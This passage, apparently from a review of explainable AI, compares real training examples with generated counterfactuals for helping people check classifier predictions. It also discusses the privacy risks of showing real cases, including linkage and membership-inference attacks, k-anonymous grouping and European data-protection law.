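| | Five images of the predicted species | One image from each of five species |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 33 | 27 |
| Right predictions accepted | 91.0% | 79.8% |
| Wrong predictions rejected | 22.3% | 49.3% |
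| All judgements correct | 54.6% | 64.6% |

(An appendix gives the group sizes as 35 and 25, but the number of recorded answers fits 33 and 27.)

People who saw training photographs of only the predicted species accepted more than three quarters of the wrong predictions, probably because the search finds the best available support for a prediction whether it is right or wrong. Suppose the classifier mistakes an elegant tern for a Caspian tern. The training set has about 30 photographs of each species, and the search picks the five of Caspian terns that most resemble the query image. Someone who doesn't know that other terns look almost the same has no reason to reject the label.

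An elegant tern among the images gives them a reason, and the mixed set usually included the correct species. The classifier that Nguyen and colleagues started from ranked the correct species first for 85.9% of test images and in its top five for 97.5%. When its first choice was wrong, the correct species was therefore in the top five about 82% of the time. It was second only about 51% of the time, so a single contrasting image from the second-ranked species would often have shown another wrong species.

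The mixed set also made people more suspicious of correct predictions, but general suspicion doesn't explain the whole result. If the first group had rejected more predictions at random, until it rejected the same share of correct ones as the second group, it would have rejected about 32% of the wrong ones. The second group rejected 49%, so the contrasting images helped people find the errors.

In ordinary use, though, the mixed set could lower accuracy, because the experiment contained far more errors than the classifier normally makes. The classifier labels 88.6% of test images correctly, so about 114 of 1,000 ordinary predictions would be wrong. At the rates in the table, people who see the mixed set would catch 56 of these errors instead of 25, but they would also reject 179 correct predictions instead of 80. Their accuracy would be about 76%, compared with 83% for people who see only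 the predicted species and 89% for someone who accepts every prediction. The mixed set is better only if more than about 29% of predictions are wrong, or if missing an error is much worse than rejecting a correct prediction. People might also behave differently if they knew that errors were rare.

Nguyen and colleagues drew all their participants from their own institution and did not filter out careless answers. A later talk by Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, *Probable-class Nearest-neighbor Explanations Improve AI & Human Accuracy*, reports a similar result for dog breeds, where accuracy rose from 63.6% to 69.2%. Both experiments support contrasting examples over same-class examples, but neither included generated images, so the results don't show whether real examples work better than generated ones.

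Other studies have found that cases can make people too willing to agree with a system. *Play MNIST For Me!* (2021) reports two experiments with 349 people in all, in which similar cases made a classifier's mistakes seem more correct. Van der Waa and colleagues tested a simulated app that advised people with diabetes on insulin, and found that participants who received examples followed the advice even when it was wrong.

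### Typical examples instead of the nearest

Same-class examples mislead less if they are typical of the class. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (Ford and Keane, 2025) tested this with 98 people, using handwritten digits in Kannada, an Indian script that the participants were not expected to know. Each participant judged 36 predictions, half of them wrong, using three training images of the predicted class. One group saw the nearest images and the other saw typical ones.

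To find typical images, Ford and Keane's method builds a prototype of the class by taking the median of each pixel over all the training images in that class. It then picks the images that differ least from the prototype in the regions that matter most to the classifier. The printed formula does not contain the query, so unless an earlier step narrows the choice, every query with the same predicted digit gets the same three images.

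People who saw typical images rated wrong predictions as less correct than the other group did (2.49 against 2.83 on a scale from 1 to 5), and rated right predictions almost the same (4.33 against 4.35). They also judged more of the predictions correctly (70% against 65%) and took less time on each (12.9 seconds against 15.7).

The typical images were farther from the query, at an average distance of 6.87 compared with 4.92. Benchmarks score closer examples higher, but here closeness made an example less useful for checking the prediction. A digit that really belongs to the class should resemble its typical members as well as its oddest ones, whereas a misclassified digit may resemble only the odd ones, which a nearest-neighbour search then returns.

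This experiment also used only real cases. Together with the bird study, it suggests that the nearest neighbour of the same class is a poor example to show someone who is trying to catch errors, though it is useful for measuring how well the data support a prediction. Ford and Keane did not test contrasting digits, so it is unclear whether they would have helped more than typical ones.

### Comparative examples in a drawing game

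In *The Effects of Example-Based Explanations in a Machine Learning Interface*, Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook (2019) got a less favourable result for comparisons between classes. Their 1,150 participants played QuickDraw, an online game in which a classifier tries to recognise what people sketch. Someone asked to draw an avocado then saw either "normative" examples, which were other people's drawings of avocados, or "comparative" examples, which were similar drawings from other classes, such as pears and potatoes.

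As Delaney and colleagues describe the results, the examples made a difference only when the classifier failed to recognise the drawing. In those cases, normative examples improved people's ratings of how well they understood the system and how capable it was, but comparative examples did not. Cai and colleagues suggest that people found the comparative examples surprising. Delaney and colleagues add that a player could see drawings from three other classes at once, which may have been confusing.

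This does not necessarily contradict the bird study. The players already knew what they had drawn, so they did not need help to notice a mistake, and the experiment measured their opinions rather than their accuracy. Which examples count as contrastive also depends on the starting label. If the classifier mistook an avocado for a pear, "pear" is the predicted label, so the helpful avocados were the contrast under the definition used for contrastive training examples. The experiment did not include generated drawings.

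### Training cases and closest counterfactuals in a game

The nearest thing to a direct test of real against generated cases comes from Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*. They compared the closest counterfactuals with ones they call "computationally plausible". To make a counterfactual plausible, they allowed the search to return only cases from the training data. A program computed both, but one group saw real training cases and the other saw generated ones. (The training data were themselves artificial.)

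Participants had to feed a pack of aliens for 12 rounds by choosing how many leaves of each of five plants to give them. The pack grew or shrank according to a model's prediction for that diet. Nobody told participants that more of plant 2 helped only if the diet also contained one or two leaves of plant 4, or at least four leaves of plant 5. After every second round, participants saw their last two choices and, for each, a diet that would have worked better.

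Suppose a player feeds three leaves of plant 2 and three of plant 4. The closest counterfactual could reduce plant 4 to two leaves. If the training data don't contain that diet, the nearest real case might also have one more leaf each of plants 1, 2 and 5. The player then sees four differences, of which only those in plants 2 and 4 matter. Kuhl and colleagues trained the model on a small sample so that the two kinds of feedback would differ. If they drew it at random, the sample contained only about 28% of the possible diets.

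They had expected the training cases to work better, because repeated exposure to representative cases should help people understand the data. The opposite happened. Players who saw the closest counterfactuals had significantly larger packs in the last two rounds. But they were no better at naming which plants mattered:

| | Closest generated cases | Training cases |
|---|---|---|
| Players analysed | 40 | 34 |
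| Correct answers about which plants matter (of 5) | 2.85 | 3.21 |
| Correct answers about which plants don't (of 5) | 3.13 | 3.18 |
| Rating of how much the feedback helped (of 5) | 3.70 | 3.64 |

Guessing would give 2.5 correct answers in the second and third rows. None of the differences between the groups in this table is statistically significant. (Delaney and colleagues summarise the study as finding no evidence that people could tell the methods apart, which fits the survey answers but leaves out the result of the game.)

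The result favours generated cases as a guide to what to change, but pack size exaggerates the difference. Each round multiplies the previous pack, so a player who finds, one round sooner, a diet that doubles the pack ends with twice as many aliens. Kuhl and colleagues also excluded more people from the training-case group for careless or repetitive answers, 16 of 50 compared with 10 of 50.

The game also removed most of the advantages that a real case might have. Players knew nothing about aliens, so they could not recognise a realistic diet. Both groups saw feedback in the same form, which did not present the training cases as evidence about anyone's past experience. Players could change any plant in the diet, so an unrealistic suggestion did no harm. A loan applicant might care that a suggested combination of income and debt belongs to someone the bank has approved, but this experiment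 could not measure that.

Studies have produced mixed evidence on whether contrasting cases generally help people understand a model. Warren and colleagues tested a simulated app much like the one in the blood-alcohol example. Participants saw the app's decisions, with or without explanations, and then predicted its answers for new drinkers. Delaney and colleagues report that participants who had seen counterfactuals did better than those who had seen causal explanations or none. In the insulin study, however, neither counterfactuals nor examples improved people's predictions.

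### Real and synthetic images for understanding network units

Real images did better than synthetic ones in a related experiment on individual units, the small computing elements of a network. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2021) showed people either real photographs that make a unit respond strongly or images synthesised to maximise its response. They then asked which of two new photographs the unit would respond to more. People were right 92% of the time with real images and 82% with synthetic ones, compared with 50% for guessing. In a follow-up, *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), several of the same researchers covered part of a photograph in two different places and asked which cover changed the unit's response more.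 Accuracy was 68% with synthetic images, 66–67% with alternatives that included real ones, and 60% with no images, so real images had no advantage when the question was about the effect of a change. Both experiments are only indirect evidence here, because neither explained a classifier's decision and the real images were not contrasting training cases.

### The counterfactuals people make and prefer

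Delaney and colleagues asked people to make counterfactuals themselves. They gave 42 computer science students 50 handwritten digits that a network had misclassified. The students saw the network's answer and the correct answer for each digit, then edited the image so that the network would label it correctly. Five more students did the same with 30 misclassified drawings. Delaney and colleagues then compared the edited images with the output of four generators, including Wachter's method and CFproto.

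The students made much larger changes than three of the generators did. When the network had mistaken a helicopter for a mushroom, the students drew rotor blades, while the generators altered a few pixels in ways that are hard to see. Half of the students who edited digits were told to make the smallest possible changes. Their edits were smaller than the other half's, but still larger than the computed ones.

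The students' images were also more typical of the correct class by most measures. For example, the network gave their digits an average probability of 0.94 for that class, compared with 0.33 to 0.66 for the generated digits. But on a measure of how well an image fits among its neighbours, two of the generators did better than the students on both datasets.

Part of the difference may come from the analysis. For each misclassified image, Delaney and colleagues averaged all the students' edits into one picture and compared that with a single picture from each generator. Averaging removes individual oddities, so the averaged picture can be more typical than any student's own drawing. The task also encouraged large edits, since a student who wants a program to recognise a 5 has good reason to draw a very clear one.

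Delaney and colleagues conclude that people prefer counterfactuals close to a class prototype. They asked people to correct images, but did not test whether the corrected images would help someone else understand the network, or compare them with real training images as explanations. Still, the result weakens the assumption that people would naturally choose the smallest change, and typical training images may be closer to what people draw.

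Proximity also predicts people's preferences poorly for tabular data. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) reports a pilot study in which 20 online workers chose among counterfactuals. Their favourite matched the one that a proximity measure would rank first in only 63.8% of cases. In a second study, 41 people considered realistic credit applications over two days. A model of how people evaluate and select counterfactuals, built from the results, predicted the participants' preferred option with 84.4% accuracy. This fits the idea that the difficulty of a change depends on the person.

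Recent studies still tend to compare generated cases with each other. In *iFlip* (2026), participants rate ten altered news sentences from each of three generation methods for completeness, understandability and cohesiveness. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) describes a study that compares people's ratings of counterfactuals from CFproto with automatic scores. Neither study includes real training cases for comparison. Studies of real examples likewise leave out generated ones. In *How Do Visual Explanations Foster End Users’ Appropriate Trust in Machine Learning?* (2020), for instance, Yang, Huang and colleagues varied whether examples appeared as images or charts and whether they were arranged in a grid, a tree or a graph.

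A better test would show three groups the same queries. One group would also see the nearest unlike neighbour, another would see a generated counterfactual at about the same distance, and the third would see no example. Matching the distances matters because the examples shown to Kuhl's two groups differed both in how far they were from the query and in whether they were real. The researchers would also need to measure several results separately, such as whether people can predict the model's answers, catch its errors and choose a workable change.

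### Dodge's objections to explaining by cases

Dodge (2022), in *Position*, argues that designers should generally avoid explaining predictions with training cases, for four reasons: people dislike such explanations, similarity is a weak link between cases, cases are weak evidence for a decision, and the method needs data that may be unavailable. In one example, a program justifies its prediction about a defendant by stating that 6 of 10 identical people in the training set reoffended. In another, an insurance customer learns about a similar driver who had an accident the following year.

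Two experiments provide most of the evidence that people dislike explanations based on similar cases. Binns and colleagues compared four styles of written explanation. People found decisions explained by a similar case less appropriate and the process less fair, mostly when they could compare the styles side by side. Dodge and colleagues repeated the comparison with a model trained on real data about defendants, and case-based explanations again came last. Some participants objected that too few people matched to justify the decision.

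Neither experiment seems to have tested a contrasting case. The real cases, Claire and the reoffenders, support the prediction, as a nearest like neighbour does. One of the preferred styles, which Dodge calls sensitivity, is close to a generated counterfactual. It states, for example, that the prediction would have been different if the defendant had been in their thirties. The results therefore suggest that people prefer generated contrasts to real supporting cases when they judge fairness, but they don't show how people would judge a real contrast, such as a similar defendant who did not reoffend.

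Ratings are also an unreliable guide to usefulness. Ford and Keane's typical images helped people find errors, but people did not rate them as more helpful or trust the system more. In Kuhl's game, the two groups gave similar ratings even though one did better. It still matters whether people dislike an explanation if it is meant to make a decision acceptable to the person it affects.

Dodge objects to similarity because the same distance can reverse the prediction near the decision boundary but make no difference far from it. Missing features make this worse. Suppose the query is at (0, 0) and two training cases are at (1, 1) and (0.2, 3). The case at (1, 1) is nearer, at a distance of 1.4 compared with 3.0. But if the dataset records only the first feature, the other case seems nearer, at 0.2 compared with 1. An insurer that knows a customer's mileage but not how much they drink can make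 this mistake.

The difficulty is real, and Microsoft's design guidance also lists similarity criteria that mean nothing to users as a common pitfall. But part of the objection applies mainly to supporting cases. If the classifier gives a contrasting case a different label, the boundary is no farther away than that case, whatever the region. Missing features also affect generated counterfactuals, and Dodge partly concedes this by expecting every style of explanation to suffer. A generated driver has no drinking habits at all, whereas Claire's unrecorded habits may have contributed to her accident and so to her recorded label, though a reader can't tell whether they did.

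The claim that cases are weak evidence has the most support. A few similar people do not prove that a decision was right, and sometimes they count against it. In Dodge and colleagues' data, 16% of test cases received an explanation that contradicted the prediction, because fewer than half of the identical people had the predicted label. Dodge also notes that cases don't show the decision boundary, which generated counterfactuals describe more directly. The results from Kuhl's game agree with this, at least for people who want to know what to change.

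However, such a contradiction is a useful warning to someone checking a decision, and a system that hid it would be less informative. The bird study supports this, since people rejected more than twice as many wrong predictions when they saw evidence for other species. Dodge prefers visual methods such as saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a prediction. But Nguyen and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which neighbours improved people's decisions about images more than methods like these did.

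Designers can combine real examples with altered inputs. *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs* (Suresh, Lewis and colleagues, 2021) describes an interface for heart traces that shows a query's nearest neighbours alongside an editor. Users can look at real patients, change the trace and see how the output changes.

Dodge's last objection is that a system can show cases only if it still has access to the training data and permission to reveal them. Experiments on usefulness cannot resolve this objection, but a system may not need to keep all the data. Nguyen and colleagues also used neighbours to correct the bird classifier's predictions, and when they searched only a random third of the training images, accuracy fell from 88.4% to 88.2%. They did not repeat the experiment with people on the smaller set, where the nearest images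 would have been somewhat less similar to the query. Permission is easy to obtain for published bird photographs, but a bank cannot assume that its customers would agree to appear in other people's explanations.

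## Privacy studies: what showing a real case discloses

In lending and medicine, a contrastive training example is another person's record, so showing it discloses facts about that person. Removing the name gives little protection, because someone can combine the explanation with outside knowledge to work out whose record it came from. Goethals, Sörensen and Martens (2022) call this an explanation linkage attack in *The privacy issue of counterfactual explanations*.

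### What one explanation gives away

A later version of the study appears in Goethals's doctoral thesis, *Explaining prediction models to address ethical issues in business and society* (2024). It separates private attributes, such as income, from quasi-identifiers, such as age, sex and city. Other people can often find out someone's quasi-identifiers, and a combination of them may fit only one person. Goethals cites an older estimate that postcode, sex and date of birth together identify 87% of US citizens. A rough calculation shows why the figure is so high. Two sexes and 80 years of birth dates give about 58,000 combinations. If each of an area's 10,000 residents were equally likely to have any of these combinations, about 84% would share theirs with nobody else in the area.

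Goethals invents a loan applicant called Lisa, whose nearest unlike neighbour in the bank's training set is a customer called Fiona. The bank tells Lisa that she would have got the loan if she were three years older, lived in Antwerp and earned $10,000 more.

| Feature | Lisa | Change the bank mentions | What Lisa can infer about Fiona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 21 | Three years older | 24 |
| Sex | Female | None | Female |
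| City | Brussels | Antwerp | Antwerp |
| Income | $50,000 | $10,000 more | $60,000 |
| Relationship status | Single | None | Single |
| Loan | Refused | Approved | Approved |

Fiona is the only 24-year-old woman from Antwerp in the training set. If Lisa knows who the bank's customers are, she now knows Fiona's income, relationship status and loan decision. The bank never mentioned relationship status, but Lisa can infer it because any feature the bank leaves out must be the same for Fiona as for Lisa. She can only do this if she knows that the example is a real customer.

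In medicine, the label itself may be the most sensitive fact. If a classifier predicts that a patient does not have an illness, the contrastive training example is the record of someone labeled as having it.

### Hiding each person in a group

As a remedy, Goethals and two co-authors propose making each explanation fit at least $k$ people in the training set. Their program replaces exact quasi-identifiers with ranges or lists. In the example, it widens the age to 24–27 to include Gina, a 27-year-old woman from Antwerp whom the classifier also approves. The description now fits three customers, because 26-year-old Ingrid falls in the range too.

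Ingrid has the same income and relationship status as Fiona, but the classifier refuses her, so Lisa could follow the bank's advice and still not get the loan. Goethals measures this problem with "pureness", the share of the feature combinations covered by an explanation that receive the desired prediction. In the example, the classifier approves applicants with this income and relationship status at ages 24 and 25 and refuses them at 26 and 27, so the pureness is 50%.

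The wider range is also less precise. For a numeric feature, Goethals measures this loss as the width of the range divided by the feature's full range in the data. Ages run from 23 to 70, so a three-year range gives a loss of 3/47, or 6.4%. City and sex are still exact, so the average loss over the three quasi-identifiers is 2.1%.

Goethals tested the method on six datasets with $k=10$, using random forests and the plain version of NICE, which returns real neighbours. The method starts from the real neighbour and adds similar people with the wanted prediction until the description fits at least ten people. It then tries small adjustments, repeats the whole search three times and keeps the best result. Goethals compared this with a standard algorithm that anonymises a whole dataset before anyone draws explanations from it.

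| Dataset | People with a unique combination | Detail lost, grouping each explanation | Pureness | Detail lost, grouping the whole dataset | Pureness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 3.2% | 0.6% | 99.8% | 16.0% | 90.3% |
| Contraceptive choice | 4.4% | 3.8% | 93.2% | 7.1% | 69.2% |
| German credit | 83.7% | 21.4% | 98.5% | 59.6% | 90.5% |
| Heart disease | 4.6% | 2.8% | 100% | 53.0% | 100% |
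| Hospital costs | 6.3% | 3.4% | 91.4% | 26.0% | 63.8% |
| Patients' incomes | 76.2% | 10.0% | 85.3% | 36.3% | 72.4% |

Grouping only the explanations loses less detail on every dataset, because the bank does not have to remove detail from records it never shows. Grouping loses the most detail where most people are unique. In the credit data, nobody shared a combination of quasi-identifiers with nine others before grouping. Goethals assumes an attacker who knows who is in the data. For an outsider who does not, the share of unique people overstates the danger, since someone unique among 1,000 borrowers may match many people in the population.

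A range with 100% pureness can even be an advantage. An applicant who learns that either a teacher or a nurse would have got the loan has more options than one who learns only about the teacher. But people in small groups tend to get vaguer explanations, because fewer others share their characteristics. The average loss of detail was larger for the minority group in five of the six datasets.

Grouping also leaves the private attributes exact. Two of the three women who fit the widened description earn $60,000 and are single, so guessing this about any one of them would be right two times in three. If all three had the same income, anyone who knew a woman was in the group would learn her income. Goethals acknowledges this weakness and adds that an attacker may have background knowledge or combine several explanations.

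### Collecting many records

Someone who can request explanations repeatedly may learn about many people. Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, studied explanations that return the training records that most influenced a prediction. These records pose a similar risk to contrastive examples because each one is certain to be in the training set, although they are not necessarily contrastive themselves.

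One study trained logistic regression models on 2,000 census records, 2,000 hospital records and 1,800 pictures of dogs and fish. It then requested an explanation of each training case and checked whether that case was among the five records returned. The case was returned for 63% of the hospital patients, 24% of the pictures and 21% of the people in the census data. Anyone who already has a person's details could therefore often confirm that the person was in the hospital's data. A nearest unlike neighbour cannot confirm membership in quite this way, because if the classifier labels a training case correctly, the search excludes that case from its own explanation.

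Shokri and colleagues also tried to recover whole training sets by choosing queries for which the records already found would have no influence. They recovered 1,790 of the 1,800 pictures, but only 4–5% of the census and hospital records. The number of features limits this method, and the pictures had 2,048 features, while the other two datasets had 104 and 127. Asking for explanations of records already recovered worked better on those two datasets, typically reaching a connected group of about 170 census records or 230 hospital records, roughly a tenth of each training set.

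Unusual people were often more exposed. Children under ten made up 0.2% of the hospital data, and all of them appeared in their own five-record explanations, though each training set included only about four such children. The pattern did not hold for every small group. In the census data, 16% of Black people appeared in their own explanations, compared with 21% of people overall. Shokri and colleagues call these findings preliminary.

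Explanations that use nearest unlike neighbours would expose some customers more than others. A customer near the edge of a class can appear in many explanations, while one surrounded by others with the same label may never appear, because one of those others is always closer to the query. In the earlier loan example, the refused customer whom a clerk had recorded as approved would be shown to applicants across most of the range of refused scores. The bank's mistake would therefore disclose that customer's record more widely than anyone else's.

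### Generated and hybrid counterfactuals can leak too

A generated counterfactual can reveal whether a person was in the training set, even though it is not anybody's record. Training tends to push the decision boundary away from the training cases, so an unusually long distance between a person's record and their counterfactual suggests that the record was used in training. Membership alone can be sensitive, for example if everyone in the data was treated for the same illness.

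Babaei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Privacy of Counterfactuals by Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks*, presented in June 2026, compared two versions of DiCE with NICE and Wachter's method. The simulated attacker could not use the classifier. It had only a collection of released counterfactuals and 500 other people's records from the same population, and it had to separate training cases from other cases. The table shows how often it gave a random training case a higher score than a random other case, where guessing would give 0.50:

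| Method | Kind of case | Criminal recidivism | Home-equity credit | Census income | Newer census income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiCE, retrieving | Real | 0.624 | 0.534 | 0.509 | 0.510 |
| NICE | Hybrid | 0.615 | 0.515 | 0.514 | 0.511 |
| DiCE, gradient | Generated | 0.602 | 0.491 | 0.512 | 0.505 |
| Wachter's method | Generated | 0.694 | 0.495 | 0.513 | 0.513 |

Most of these results are close to what guessing would achieve. Babaei and colleagues conclude that real and hybrid cases are more vulnerable, and the credit data support that conclusion. But the highest score in the table, 0.694, is for an attack on a generated method. An older attack, which can query the classifier and trains imitations of it, also did best against a generated method, scoring 0.652 against DiCE's gradient version on the recidivism data.

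The attack scores on the recidivism data may reflect how common a profile is as well as leakage. The researchers excluded anyone identical to a training case from the comparison group. Many people in these data share all their recorded features, so this probably left the comparison group with rarer profiles than the training cases. The counterfactuals from Wachter's method were also very close to the people who had asked for them, none of whom were in the training set. An attacker could use a collection of such counterfactuals to see which profiles are common, and score well by guessing that people with those profiles were in the training set.

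An average over all training cases also understates the risk from real examples, because it includes many people whose records never appeared in an explanation. An attacker hardly needs a statistical test to tell that the people whose records did appear were in the training data. With false alarms limited to 1%, the attacker correctly identified 4.7% of the training cases in the credit data using real examples, but only 0.9% using either kind of generated case.

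Hybrid methods fall between real and generated cases in how much they disclose. NICE, one such hybrid, sometimes reproduces a real person's exact details. On the recidivism data, its counterfactuals exactly matched an average of three training records. The average was 0.76 on the older census data and almost zero on the credit data, which have 23 features. The generated cases almost never matched anyone. Goethals warns that even a slightly altered record can leave an attacker confident about the private values. Babaei and colleagues caution that a failed attack does not guarantee privacy, since a better one may succeed.

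### What European law requires

The main European ruling on explaining automated credit decisions is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as too poor. The Court held that she could demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that supplying a complex formula would not be enough.

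The Court added that the Austrian court could accept an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result. Counterfactuals give this kind of information, and a generated one, of the kind Wachter and colleagues proposed with European data-protection law in mind, can do so without showing another customer's record. The judgment does not require counterfactuals or establish that they will always be enough.

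The customer had reason to doubt the company's information, which suggested that her credit was very good although the actual assessment had found the opposite. An expert appointed by the Austrian court therefore wanted the company to supply a list of other people's scores, calculated by the same rule over the six months before and after hers. Real cases are better than artificial ones for checking such information because they show how the company treated actual people.

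The Court did not give customers a general right to such records. A company that believes an explanation would contain other people's protected data must give the information to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the customer may see.

Britain's data-protection regulator leaves more to the organisation. Out-Law News reports that *Explaining decisions made with AI*, the guidance from the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute, treats the risk to other people's data as manageable if organisations assess it and document their choices about how much detail they give. The guidance has been under review since a new data law took effect in June 2025.

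### Comparing the remedies

The simplest remedy is to show only public cases or those of people who have agreed to appear. This keeps the example real and exact, but leaves fewer candidates. If 5% of customers agree and the data vary in ten independent directions, the nearest contrast is about 1.35 times as far away under the scaling rule given earlier. That increase is modest if the volunteers resemble the other customers, but if they don't, some applicants may have no useful match.

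A bank could ask fewer people for consent by reusing a small set of typical cases. Babaei and colleagues suggest showing prototypes of each class as a defence, because an attacker then sees fewer different counterfactuals. But a typical approved customer may differ from the applicant in many ways.

Grouped cases require no volunteers and stay close to the data. On the German credit data, Goethals found that the average distance to the nearest training case was 1.2 for grouped cases with $k=10$, compared with 2.5 to 2.9 for the three hybrid versions of NICE. Unlike hybrids, grouping also guarantees a minimum number of possible matches. Hybrids can give more precise advice, since they contain exact values and their particular combination has been tested on the classifier.

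Differential privacy is a stricter alternative to both. It adds controlled noise so that no single person's record can change the output much. Babaei and colleagues recommend considering it for counterfactual generators. Goethals leaves its effect on the quality of explanations to future research.

An organisation can also restrict real examples to developers who check labels or to clinicians already bound by confidentiality, and give the people affected a generated counterfactual instead. The insiders see the exact record, including details that grouping would blur. But a rejected applicant cannot check how the bank treated similar people and has to rely on a regulator or a court to do it.
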